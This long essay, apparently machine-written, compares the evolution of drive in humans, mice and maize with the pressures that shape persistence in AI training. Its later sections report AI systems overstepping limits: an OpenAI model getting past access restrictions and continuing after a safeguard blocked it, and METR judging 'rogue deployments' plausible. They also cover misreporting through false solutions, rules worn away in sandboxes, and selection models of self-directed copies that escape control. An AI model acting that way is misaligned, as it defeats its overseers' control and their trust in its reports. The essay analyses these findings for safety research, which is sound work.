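Three small studies point towards an intermediate optimum for something like drive, but none is convincing alone. They are also not quite independent support for the idea, because they measured different traits and each team tested other traits for which it found no such curve. Weiss and colleagues say it is too soon to know the shape of the relationship. If the peaks are real, they all lie at or above the average, so the studies give no sign that ordinary striving lowers fitness.

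### What status is worth in children

Far more data exist on status, which many ambitious people want. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. The studies measured status by physical strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and measured reproduction in several ways, including the number of wives, births and surviving children.

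Higher-status men had greater reproductive success. The average effect was 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31), on a scale where small values are nearly equal to correlations. The effect for nonhuman primates was 0.80. Human societies evidently weaken the link between rank and reproduction, as one would expect if coalitions restrain dominant men and most men can marry.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested whether farming had made status more valuable. If foragers were too egalitarian for rank to matter, status should have a smaller effect on men's reproductive success among them. The effect was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for gardeners, 0.18 for plough farmers and 0.29 for herders, and these differences could be due to chance. High-status men have therefore had somewhat more children even in societies where people mock boastful hunters.

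Ambitious men do not always get the status they want. If drive and status correlate at 0.3, and drive affects a man's number of children only through status, then drive would correlate with reproduction at about 0.06 (0.3 times 0.19, the correlation between status and reproduction). If the spread in men's family sizes is 60% of the average, fathers would exceed other men in drive by 0.034 standard deviations. With no effect in women and a heritability of 0.4, average drive would rise by one standard deviation in about 150 generations, or a little over 4,000 years. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.06 would take more than 2,000 men, so the Tsimane and Ache studies could easily have missed it.

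The calculation omits any reproductive losses caused by striving for status. A man who spent ten years trying to become headman and failed appears in such studies only as a man of low status. If the attempt also led him to neglect his garden and marry late, status looks more beneficial than it is, because his ambition reduced the size of his family. To measure the fitness of ambition, researchers would have to compare everyone who tried with everyone who did not.

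### Too few people at the extreme

None of these samples can reveal much about extreme drive. The expected number of individuals more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.3 among the 215 men and 0.03 among the 22 chimpanzees. The studies compare moderately driven individuals with moderately easy-going ones, and any statement about extreme drive relies on extending a fitted curve beyond the data.

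Under the stabilizing selection described earlier, someone three standard deviations from the best level has 20% fewer descendants. If family sizes vary by 60% of the average, a study would need about 70 such people to detect the loss reliably. About one person in 740 is that extreme, so researchers would need questionnaires from about 52,000 people in a society without contraception. The whole Tsimane population, children included, is much smaller than that.

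Even a survey of 70 driven men might be too small, because some extreme strivers have had enormous families. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that the reproductive benefits of status peaked in early states and empires, where rulers controlled access to large numbers of women. Suppose ordinary men had five surviving children and extremely driven men had four, except that one in 300 of the driven men became a ruler and had 400. The driven men would then average 5.3, and selection would favour extreme drive even though 299 of every 300 such men had fewer surviving children than ordinary men. If only one in 500 became a ruler, the average would be 4.8 and selection would act against extreme drive. In either case, a survey of 70 driven men would most likely include no ruler.

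Rulers of this kind have existed for only a few thousand years, so they can't have shaped human character for long. But the example shows why the typical outcome for driven people is a poor guide to the average outcome.

### Smaller families in modern countries

Rich countries have large samples, but contraception has changed what determines family size. Weiss and colleagues cite an American study in which less conscientious people and more extraverted people had more children and grandchildren. In 2012, the psychologist Markus Jokela reported that more conscientious American women had fewer children, and that the link was stronger among women born later in the twentieth century. But PsyPost describes a study of 255 Serbians over 50 in which conscientiousness did not predict the number of children, though three other broad traits did.

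Genetic data show a similar pattern for educational achievement. In a 2017 analysis of more than 100,000 Icelanders by Augustine Kong and colleagues, people who carried more of the variants associated with long schooling had fewer children and had them later, and the effect was stronger in women. The average genetic score for schooling fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Schooling depends on much besides drive, but working towards distant goals helps people succeed in it.

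Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies in which richer men in industrial societies had slightly more children, largely because poor men were more likely to be childless. Ambition may therefore increase men's fertility a little while reducing women's. Long training and demanding careers take up the years when women can most easily have children, while a man with a good income can become a father later.

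None of this explains why strong drive was already rare in earlier centuries. Careful planning can help a woman with contraception have only the two children she wants, but in a village without contraception it might have helped her keep a sixth child alive. Present-day selection has also had only a few generations to act, and other causes can easily outweigh it. Among Finnish military conscripts, average scores on several traits, including achievement striving, rose by 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations between men born in 1962 and men born in 1976, which is too fast for genetic change to explain.

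### Mice bred to run

Offspring counts can't show what would happen if selection favoured drive strongly and steadily. In 1993, the biologist Theodore Garland and his colleagues began an experiment that comes close to testing this in mice. Laboratory mice will run on a wheel for hours without a reward, and some run much more than others. The researchers divided a varied stock of mice into eight lines. In each generation, they gave young mice a wheel for six days and counted its turns on the last two days. In four lines, they chose as parents the male and female from each family that had run the most. In the other four, they chose parents without regard to running.

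After ten generations, mice in the selected lines ran about 70% farther per day than the controls. After roughly 20 generations they ran about three times as far, mostly because they ran faster rather than for more hours. The increase then stopped, although the researchers kept breeding the best runners.

This selection was much stronger than anything in the human data. The best of five siblings is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the family's mean, whereas the Tsimane fathers exceeded other men by about a tenth of that. But the experiment shows that a population can quickly become far more active at one pursuit without needing a new mental organ or new mutations.

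The mice also became smaller and leaner and had higher resting levels of a stress hormone. In two of the four lines, a previously rare gene variant that halves the muscle mass of the hind legs became common. The brain's reward system changed too. Ritalin, which affects the chemical messenger dopamine, reduced running in the selected mice but not in the controls.

Breeding mice for one kind of persistence, long daily running, had the side effect of making them less willing to work for short runs. In a 2007 test by Terry Belke and Garland, mice had to press a lever to unlock the wheel. When each unlocking allowed 30 minutes of running, nearly all the mice in both groups kept pressing. When it allowed only 90 seconds, almost all the control mice still completed the session, but few of the selected mice did. Belke and Garland suggested that selection for long daily running had made short runs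 less rewarding.

The plateau remains partly unexplained. In 2013, Vincent Careau and colleagues examined 31 generations of records on nearly 18,000 mice and found no evidence in litter sizes that the best runners had begun to breed poorly, which would have let natural selection cancel the researchers' choices. The selected lines had lost some genetic variation, but too little to account for the halt. The plateau is a reason for caution when applying the breeder's equation over many generations.

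Heavy running might still be harmful in the wild, even though the mice had good litter sizes in cages. They had unlimited food, no predators and no rivals for territory, and the researchers provided each of them with a mate. A wild mouse that spent its nights running would have to find the extra food and would encounter more predators. The mice also resemble tireless athletes more than ambitious people, because wheel running has no distant goal and part of the improvement came from better legs and lungs.

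### A century of selection on maize

An experiment on maize at the University of Illinois shows that selection can go much farther than the plateau might suggest before a population runs out of genetic variation. In 1896, the chemist Cyril Hopkins measured the oil and protein in 163 ears of one variety. The average oil content was 4.7%, and no ear had much more than 6%. He planted seed from the oiliest ears, and he and his successors repeated the procedure every year, except for a short break during the Second World War.

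After 100 generations, the high-oil line averaged about 20% oil, more than three times the highest value among the original ears. Another line, bred from the least oily ears, fell close to zero. The lines selected for protein also moved far beyond the original range. After 48 generations, the breeders reversed the direction of selection in some of the lines, and these responded, so the earlier selection had not used up the variation.

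As in the coin-flip example, selection made many oil-raising variants more common, until ordinary plants carried combinations of them that no plant had in 1896. New mutations probably contributed in later generations.

Human conscientiousness depends on even more genetic variants than oil content in maize appears to, so a shortage of genetic variation probably doesn't explain the present average level of drive. The maize experiment does not show that drive would respond to selection as readily as oil content did, since the running mice stopped responding after about 20 generations. It also doesn't show that a higher average would be good for the population. High-oil maize yields much less grain than ordinary maize and survives because breeders plant it separately and choose its parents. A hundred human generations take about 2,800 years, and the studies of human offspring cover two or three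 generations at most.

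## Which of these pressures act in AI training

The breeders who selected mice for running and maize for oil decided which individuals would reproduce, and they provided food and protection that wild animals and plants don't get. AI developers have at least as much control. They choose what earns a high score, how long an attempt may last and which trained systems to keep. A pressure that restrains human drive therefore acts in AI training only if developers put it there, deliberately or by accident, or if any agent with limited resources would face it.

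| What limits drive in people | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|
| Death before the goal is reached | A time limit and a discount on later rewards, which developers set |
| Courtship and parenting | None |
| Limited time and energy | A limited budget of computing |
| Contests with rivals | Only where systems train against each other |
| Coalitions against upstarts | Human ratings, safety training and the withdrawal of models |
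| Dangers that strike all relatives at once | Copies share their errors, but training usually rewards the average score |
| Better uses of the time | Present, but an agent learns to quit only if persisting lowers its score |

### Deadlines instead of death

In reinforcement learning, developers can make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. This has the same mathematical effect as a person's yearly chance of survival. A γ of 0.9997, for example, leaves a reward 1,000 steps away with 74% of its value, which matches a hunter-gatherer's chance of living to finish a 20-year project. Unlike hunter-gatherers with their death rate, developers can choose γ, and they can set it to 1 so that delay does not reduce the reward at all.

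Each attempt also ends after a limited number of steps, and nothing that happens later affects its score, so training on one-hour tasks never directly rewards a plan that takes ten years.

The end of an attempt also differs from death because a copy of a model in a training run has no later prospects to protect. If giving up and failing recklessly both score zero, the copy has as little reason for caution as an animal whose reproductive success depends entirely on a single battle. Developers can restore some caution by scoring a reckless failure lower than an early retreat.

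### Many needs or one score

Courtship and parenting have no counterpart in training, and removing them makes single-mindedness much more advantageous. In the earlier model of status, health and child care, fitness was √s × √h × √c, and someone who spent 90% of their time on status lost 75% of the maximum. Without health and child care, fitness is just √s, so full commitment to status is best, and someone who spends 90% of their time on it loses only 5% of the maximum.

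Developers often score conduct as well as success, for example by asking people whether an answer is honest. The effect depends on how they combine the two scores. Suppose an agent divides its effort between the task and good conduct, with diminishing returns on each. If developers multiply the scores, an agent that ignores conduct gets zero. If they add them, with weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for conduct, the same agent still gets 99.4% of the maximum. Training often adds scores, while natural selection mostly multiplies them, because an early death cancels any other advantages.

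In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) show how adding up scores for competing considerations can fail. In their example, an assistant must send or withhold a document. A more urgent request raises the value of sending, and more sensitive contents raise the value of withholding. If the assistant gives urgency any fixed positive weight, a sufficiently urgent request will almost certainly make it send the document, even where people never approve of sending.

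Brennan and colleagues chose the weights that best fitted a simulated environment in which urgency and sensitivity ran from 0.25 to 3. At a sensitivity of 2.5, people never approved, but the weights still gave a 29% chance of sending when urgency was 3, and more than a 50% chance when urgency was above 3.4. This result applies to systems with fixed weights on the two values, not to every system with a single score. Developers usually fit their scoring models to many human judgements, so the weights can differ from one situation to another.

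### Charging for time

Like an animal, an AI agent that persists at one task has less time for others. Whether it learns to quit depends on how developers arrange its tasks.

Suppose an agent is trained on problems that look alike, but half are impossible and it has a 10% chance of solving each of the others at every step. If each training attempt consists of one problem and 100 steps, and only solutions score, an agent that never gives up solves half of the problems. One that gives up on each problem after ten steps solves about a third, so training will favour the agent that never gives up.

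Now suppose the agent faces one long queue of such problems and takes four steps to read each new one. An agent that never gives up solves one problem on average before it gets stuck on an impossible one. An agent that leaves after ten steps solves about 2.7 problems per 100 steps for as long as the queue lasts. Training will now favour the agent that quits, even though the problems and the agents' habits are the same as before.

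A penalty for each step also teaches an agent to quit. If the penalty is a fortieth of the value of a solution, the agent should stop after 11 failures, just as the mathematician should leave her problem after 11 years. A discount factor alone gives no reason to stop, because an agent with nothing else to do loses nothing by trying. Partial credit for admitting failure doesn't either, because the agent does best by working until the last step and then admitting failure. The two together would teach quitting, because the credit would shrink the longer the agent waited.

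Developers can also reward the wrong amount of persistence. Lo and Zhao modelled this kind of error in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In each generation, an agent produces variants of itself, an evaluator keeps the one closest to a target, and the agent then gets somewhat closer by learning. The agent approaches a wrong target as fast as a right one, and producing more variants per generation always speeds up the approach.

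To apply this to persistence, suppose an agent retries after 40% of its failures, the best rate is 60%, and the evaluator's target is 70%. With the learning rates in Lo and Zhao's numerical example, the agent closes 99% of the gap to 70% in about 11 generations if it produces one variant per generation, and in about 6 if it produces ten. Its real performance improves until the retry rate reaches 60% and then gets worse, while the evaluator sees steady progress. At 70%, its lineage grows about 2.2% more slowly per generation than a lineage at 60%.

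In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, but only because a second lineage has the best behaviour from the start and never adjusts to the evaluator. If this lineage began as one agent in 10,000, it would take about 400 generations to become as numerous as the other. If every company relied on the same flawed test, such a lineage might not exist. The model also assumes that every variant moves towards the target, which makes the search easier than it would be in practice.

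### Rivals, raters and withdrawn models

Most language model training involves nothing like a fight. Some methods compare several attempts by the same model at the same problem and reinforce the better ones, but no attempt can injure another or wait for it to give up. Game-playing systems, however, can train against opponents. For example, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, against a league of earlier versions and opponents that specialized in exploiting weaknesses. In such a league, how well a tactic works depends on how common it and its counters are, as in the hawk-dove game.

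Coalitions against upstarts have a clearer counterpart in AI training. People who rate a model's answers can mark down bossy or deceptive ones, and developers can train the model to stay within limits or withdraw it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. Switching off a model is usually safe and easy for its owner, whereas foragers who attacked a violent man risked injury. But killing an upstart stopped him from having more children, while developers may still use a withdrawn model's data and methods in its successor.

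One argument in the online debate about AI risk is that this pressure makes "fanatical" systems, which pursue one fixed goal to the maximum by any means, unlikely. For example, if a system running a paint factory discovered that injuring the guards produced more red liquid, its owners would shut it down and never use that version again. Extreme harm would benefit the system only if it could defeat everyone able to stop it. Any attempt that fell short of that would end in deletion, so trial and error should lead away from such behaviour.

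A fanatical system would also do badly at ordinary work. Asked for an appealing shopfront colour, it would spend a year finding a shade 2% better than the one a moderate system would choose within days. If the owners switched from red paint to blue, a system devoted to red would have reason to resist, while a moderate one would accept the upgrade and the extra computing power that comes with it.

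This is a good argument against systems that overreach early and openly. It assumes that capabilities grow slowly enough for failed attempts to come first, and that people notice and punish the harm. The executions in Wrangham's account spared patient planners, and deletion may likewise remove conspicuous overreach but leave the kind nobody detects. Deletion also offers no protection if the owners want ruthless results.

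Later training can wear away restraint that people have taught. One agent in Brennan and colleagues' model keeps a tally of whether people rewarded finishing the task or keeping to a rule. Suppose people rewarded keeping to the rule 139 times, and the agent then enters a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. It needs about 139 contrary experiences before it breaks the rule more often than not. But it typically first breaks the rule after only about 14, because that number grows with the square root of past experience (√(2n ln 2), where n is 139).

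Experiments with small neural networks gave similar results when the networks kept retraining on their whole history. After 21 sandbox experiences per situation, these networks broke the rule 12% of the time. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 such experiences. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether large language models behave the same way.

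### Average scores and shared errors

The argument for mixed strategies also applies to copies of one AI model. In Brennan and colleagues' example, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule in the other 20%. Within a generation, every copy faces the same condition, and developers reproduce only the copies that took the rewarded action.

The fastest-growing lineage matches these shares, as it did with the valley and the plateau. Each of its copies succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a copy that always finishes the task.

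Ordinary training does not reward such hedging, because it averages scores over many attempts and a zero doesn't end the lineage. Since 80% is better than 68%, training pushes the model towards the action that is right more often. The small networks that Brennan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning did settle on a single action in each situation instead of a mixture.

If persisting is right in 80% of hard cases and nothing distinguishes the other 20%, training on average scores will produce a model that always persists. All its copies will then be wrong in the same cases, whereas some people in a group would probably have stopped. A shared fault can lead a company to withdraw every copy at once. The company bears that loss, but the training score usually doesn't include it.

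### One driven system, many copies

Nobody can copy a person with one-in-740 drive, and sexual reproduction soon breaks up an unusual combination of genes. Developers can copy a trained model's weights exactly, so even a combination that arose by luck survives intact and doesn't accumulate harmful mutations. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

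If drive followed a bell curve among trained models and a company made 740 versions, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was more than three standard deviations above average. The company could then give that version all the work. Companies train few large models from scratch, but they can save many intermediate versions and vary the instructions, which is much cheaper.

Because AI systems can be copied, extreme drive could be rare among possible systems and common among those in use. However, the choices of companies and customers determine which systems are copied. If they prefer a system that stops and asks, it will be copied just as widely, and the most driven version will go unused. Arguments that most possible minds would be ruthless have a similar weakness, because developers do not pick minds at random.

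### Whether hard problems need drive

How driven companies make an AI system depends partly on the work they want it to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argue that hard problems require tenacity. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they suggest that simple drug discoveries might be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease, but that curing ageing seems to need a dogged system that works out what it has to learn, runs its own experiments and keeps going after setbacks. Companies want systems that can solve ever harder problems, so they will make them more driven even if nobody intends to.

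Yudkowsky and Soares attribute humanity's great scientific and engineering achievements to tenacious individuals and institutions, though they accept that some people give up at the first sign of trouble. They doubt that any mind could match those achievements without some tenacity. This tenacity need not resemble human determination, as the chess computer Deep Blue had no passion for the game.

The example of training on one problem at a time supports the argument, since the agent that never gave up scored highest. The human evidence is also consistent with the claim that active people left more descendants than idle ones, at least over the ordinary range of drive. However, the reference to institutions weakens the argument about individual minds. Builders can spend 200 years on a cathedral even if each mason works on it for only ten years and goes home every evening, because plans, wages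 and new masons keep the project going.

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes organizing AI in much this way. Some systems would draft plans, people would choose among the plans, other systems would carry out limited tasks, and others would check the results. None of these systems would need a lasting goal of its own.

Drexler argues that organisms have foundational drives to survive and reproduce because those that failed to do so passed nothing on. Training adjusts a model to perform tasks better, but does not normally reward it for continuing to exist. Even discarded intermediate versions contribute information to later ones. Language models can imitate human ambition because they learn from human writing, but Drexler expects such patterns to be easier to change than a foundational drive.

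This is a strong argument against assuming that intelligent machines must want to survive, but a weaker one against persistence, because training can directly reward persistence at a task. Drexler also points out that he only has to show that steerable designs exist. Even if they do, companies may prefer one system that does the whole job.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether human history is good evidence of what an agent would do if it reasoned from one very large goal. People may seek wealth or power because evolution made them want these things for their own sake, not because they have worked out that it would serve a larger goal. Humans also took over the world without anyone planning centuries ahead, as many individuals each explored a little farther or made a slightly better tool.

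Ngo also argued that goal-directed behaviour is a set of abilities that training has to select for, so a system that mainly answers questions could be very intelligent without being goal-directed. Even a system with goals might understand them in their usual context, as people usually do. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be surer of getting one, but hardly anyone thinks of the goal that way.

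He left open the possibility that AI systems would have large goals. Some people now care about the distant future even though natural selection never rewarded plans on that scale, so goals learned in a small setting can expand. He also expected companies to want systems that could do long jobs, such as running a firm. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps selects for some of the abilities such systems would need.

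### The desire for approval

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to AI safety, proposes another reason so few people pursue distant goals ruthlessly. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he describes an evolved "Approval Reward" that makes people feel good when someone they are dealing with is pleased with them and, to some extent, when they imagine what friends or idols would think.

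Byrnes uses the example of an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor 15 years later. The student has never been a doctor, so they can't have learned the plan from past experience of that reward. Byrnes thinks the motive is nearly always approval, real or imagined, which the student can enjoy now. Someone saving for a car likewise takes pride in the plan and may tell friends about it.

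People are so used to this, he says, that they distrust anyone who starts a long plan without such a reward. If someone takes a well-paid job to give the money away, many listeners assume they really want the pay and status.

If Byrnes is right, most people abandon a plan, or never think of it, when nobody they admire would approve of the next step. This would restrain ambition even where no coalition threatened it, and a community could produce driven people by admiring them. But the idea is hard to test, because imagined approval can explain almost any act of persistence, including Andrew Wiles's years of secret work. The brain cells that Byrnes thinks produce the reward are also hypothetical.

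Byrnes expects agents built mainly by reinforcement learning to lack this reward unless programmers add it, and he says that nobody yet knows how. He thinks that rewarding a robot whenever someone sees it following a rule would teach it to want people to notice it following rules. Language models, however, imitate people who want approval, so they show some of the same behaviour. Byrnes doesn't say whether this will last as they become more capable, because he doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI.

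Current language-model agents are trained first on human writing and then with reinforcement learning, so they fall between his cases. His argument suggests that long training on task scores could weaken a restraint that developers never deliberately built in. The small networks that lost their learned rule in a sandbox make this plausible, but they had learned the rule from explicit rewards rather than by imitating people.

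### Natural selection or domestication

In a 2023 paper, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems whatever their developers intended. Selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants spread. Companies meet all three conditions when they modify models, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Companies and armies also compete, so one that gives its systems more freedom may defeat a more careful rival. After many rounds, the most common systems could be good at gaining influence and hard to shut down.

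The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development is more like domestication. Breeders select with foresight and can choose docility and obedience. Even in a ruthless market, the systems that spread are the ones people want, and these need not be selfish. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems could evolve dangerous drives if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

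Drexler also compares AI with domestic animals, but he worries that systems people select for being pleasing may become so good at pleasing that they damage people's judgement and independence.

Hendrycks and his critics differ less about drive than they seem to, because domestication can increase it. Breeders have produced docile cattle, but also sled dogs that pull for days and mice that run three times as far as ordinary ones. If customers pay for agents that finish the job, domestication will make AI systems more persistent. It may also have side effects, as it did in the mice, which became less willing to work for the chance to take a short run. Hendrycks and his critics mainly disagree about whom a persistent system would serve, which depends on who controls copying.

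Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution treats this question mathematically. Each generation is one cycle of training and release, which takes from three months to a year. "Aligned" copies of a model spend a fraction c of their resources on a service to people, while "self-directed" copies spend everything on making more copies. In a share p of generations, a failure strikes all the copies in a lineage at once. People then restore aligned copies with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. If people offer no other reward and s is above one half, the lineage that grows fastest has a share

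f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

of aligned copies, where a is the AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it. (A negative result means zero, and a result above one means that all copies are aligned.)

Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and the service takes 10% of a copy's resources. If people restore only aligned copies and the AI cannot restore itself, the best share of aligned copies is 20%. It falls to 8% if people judge correctly 90% of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 86%. Even if people judge perfectly, the best share is zero once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

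Rewards in ordinary times are more effective. If evaluators judged perfectly, a bonus equal to 10% of a copy's normal growth would make up for what the copy loses by providing the service, and full alignment would be best. But judging AI systems takes effort and everyone benefits, so people have reason to leave the work to others. Foragers faced the same problem when someone had to punish a violent man. If evaluators make mistakes, severe penalties can also backfire, because systems may gain more from appearing to comply or escaping control than from complying.

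These results rest on strong assumptions: each lineage has a fixed, inherited probability of serving people, its copies choose independently, self-directed copies always harm people, and serving people always puts the AI at a disadvantage. In today's market, AI systems attract money and computing power largely by being useful, so serving people might instead be an advantage. Selection would then favour serving people even if no failure ever occurred. Lo and Zhao's warning applies mainly to systems that can obtain computing power without satisfying the people who supply it.

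## How persistent trained AI agents are

Researchers can set an AI agent a task and record when it stops, so its persistence is easier to measure than a person's. Ambition is harder to detect. An agent that works all night on a software bug may only be doing what a user asked, whereas an agent with its own ambition would pursue some large outcome that nobody assigned. Almost all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns assigned tasks.

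Some of an agent's persistence comes from its harness, the program that runs the model, rather than from the trained model itself. The harness gives the model tools, calls it again after each step and determines when the work is finished. If it restarts the model after every failure, it can make the model look more persistent than it is. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, points out that people mostly write the harness's objectives, retries and stopping rules by hand.

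Shkolnikov proposes giving agents an internal drive instead, and has tested one part of the idea in a toy simulation without a language model. Very simple controllers took turns steering a simulated body. Each had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food, and when one expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. No controller received a reward for approaching food, but in one version the share of time spent near food rose from 3% to between 68% and 86%. The simulation shows that survival and reproduction, which ordinary training lacks, can produce goal-like behaviour in a tiny system, but not that today's agents have any such drive.

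### The length of tasks that agents complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how well agents handle longer tasks. METR records how long human experts take to complete each task, then fits a curve that relates this time to an agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

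In January 2026, METR (2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

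These hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

An agent can fail a long task because it lacks a skill, gives up or loses track of what it was doing. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that skill matters most. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every run, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, not two thirds. Random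 lapses can't explain such consistent results, though an agent that gave up on the same tasks every time would produce the same pattern.

The tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's human experts also knew little about each project beforehand, so they probably took longer than someone already doing the job would. Agents do worse on messier work, and building a company over 20 years is very messy, so a time horizon of 16 hours is almost no evidence about whether an agent could do it.

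### Going beyond the assignment

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides clearer evidence of persistence. It describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods, and that had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around the limits.

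In one test, the user told the model to report its results only inside the company, but the task's materials included instructions to publish them. The model followed the materials and spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, a step where earlier models had given up. In another test, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and continued after a safeguard blocked it. OpenAI paused internal use, added new tests and a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

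In both examples, the model exceeded its authorization to complete a task someone had given it. OpenAI did not report that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. The company chose the examples and gave no rate, so they show that this behaviour occurs but not how often.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, bears more directly on ambition. It summarizes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that agents inside these companies could have launched a small-scale "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without people knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. A plausible motive is much weaker evidence of ambition than an attempt would be. The motive also need not be a lasting ambition, since an agent might want extra running time only to finish the task it was given.

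### Knowing that a search has failed and continuing anyway

A sensibly persistent agent would stop when the evidence showed that continuing was useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven agents did this. The agents answered questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs, and in some runs the search tool returned only paragraphs about unrelated subjects. They could take at most eight actions, a limit the basic instructions did not mention.

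The agents whose judgments the researchers recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when the researchers made it answer from what it already knew. In zebrafish, signals of failure build up until they suppress swimming, but in most of these agents, recognizing failure rarely led to stopping.

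Zhang and colleagues then changed what they told the agents.

| Change | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Two small models barely changed; another often answered before seeing any real evidence |
| A stated budget with a counter | Small models answered on the last permitted action |
| A stated price for each search | Small models still waited for the deadline |
| A running count of useless results | No stopping in response to the count |
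| A rule that forces an answer after five useless results | More correct answers from every model when the tool failed |

Doubling the stated budget moved the small models' answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, but they got no more of them right when the tool had failed. They were responding to the deadline rather than to the evidence. This result does not contradict the earlier argument that penalizing time during training would teach an agent to quit, because the penalty here was only a sentence in the instructions.

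Most of the tests used fairly small models. The far more capable Claude Sonnet 5 partly adjusted when to stop based on the evidence, without being prompted to, so the problem may shrink as models improve. But it may not be easy to fix with advice. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) reports that separate decision models, which judged, for example, whether an agent should continue, change approach or abandon its task, raised costs without improving success.

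Agents also have trouble with tasks they should not carry out. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of similar tasks, one that they should complete and one that they should leave alone. They acted correctly on 80.6% of the first kind but held back on only 59.1% of the second. Every model except Claude Opus 4.7 did better at acting than at holding back.

### Problems beyond a model's ability

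The same failure appears when a model has no tool and only reasons in text. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, and which gets harder with more numbers. Under ordinary instructions, none of the models gave up on more than 1% of the puzzles, even where they mostly failed. When the instructions encouraged them to admit defeat, they still made futile attempts at more than 80% of the hardest puzzles.

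Between 57% and 68% of the futile attempts ended in a plausible but false solution. In another 30% to 40%, the model kept proposing new combinations without end. Repetition of the same steps fell from 13% of futile attempts on the easiest puzzles to 2% on the hardest. A false solution is a failure of honesty as much as of quitting, because the model stops but presents a wrong answer as correct.

Guan and colleagues attribute this to the usual way of scoring answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model loses nothing by guessing. They instead gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of failure and −1 for a wrong answer. With a chance p of being right, an answer is then worth

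p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, which is better than admitting failure only if p is above one half. Because the models hardly ever admitted failure on their own, the researchers also rewrote failed attempts as admissions and added these to the training.

In a model with 8 billion weights, the share of failures that ended in a wrong answer rather than an admission of failure fell from 65.5% to 7.0% after a change in training. In one with 14 billion, it fell from 78.6% to 1.0%. Guan and colleagues report that the models solved about as many problems as before. So a modest change in training can make an AI system much more likely to give up. But without a penalty for time, the model has no direct incentive to give up early.

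### Sunk costs

Mice, rats and people are more likely to keep waiting for a reward if they have already waited a long time. An agent's record of its earlier work might have a similar effect. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds of documents, each with a question whose answer required several linked facts. Before an agent began, they inserted a record of ten searches along a dead end. To control for the amount of text, they gave agents in other runs an equally long record about irrelevant documents.

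The dead-end record made eight of nine models less likely to switch to the productive line of search. For seven of them, the share of runs with a switch fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The drop was far larger for the eighth, Qwen3-Next, which switched in every run when it had no record, in 87% after the irrelevant record and in 23.5% after the dead-end record.

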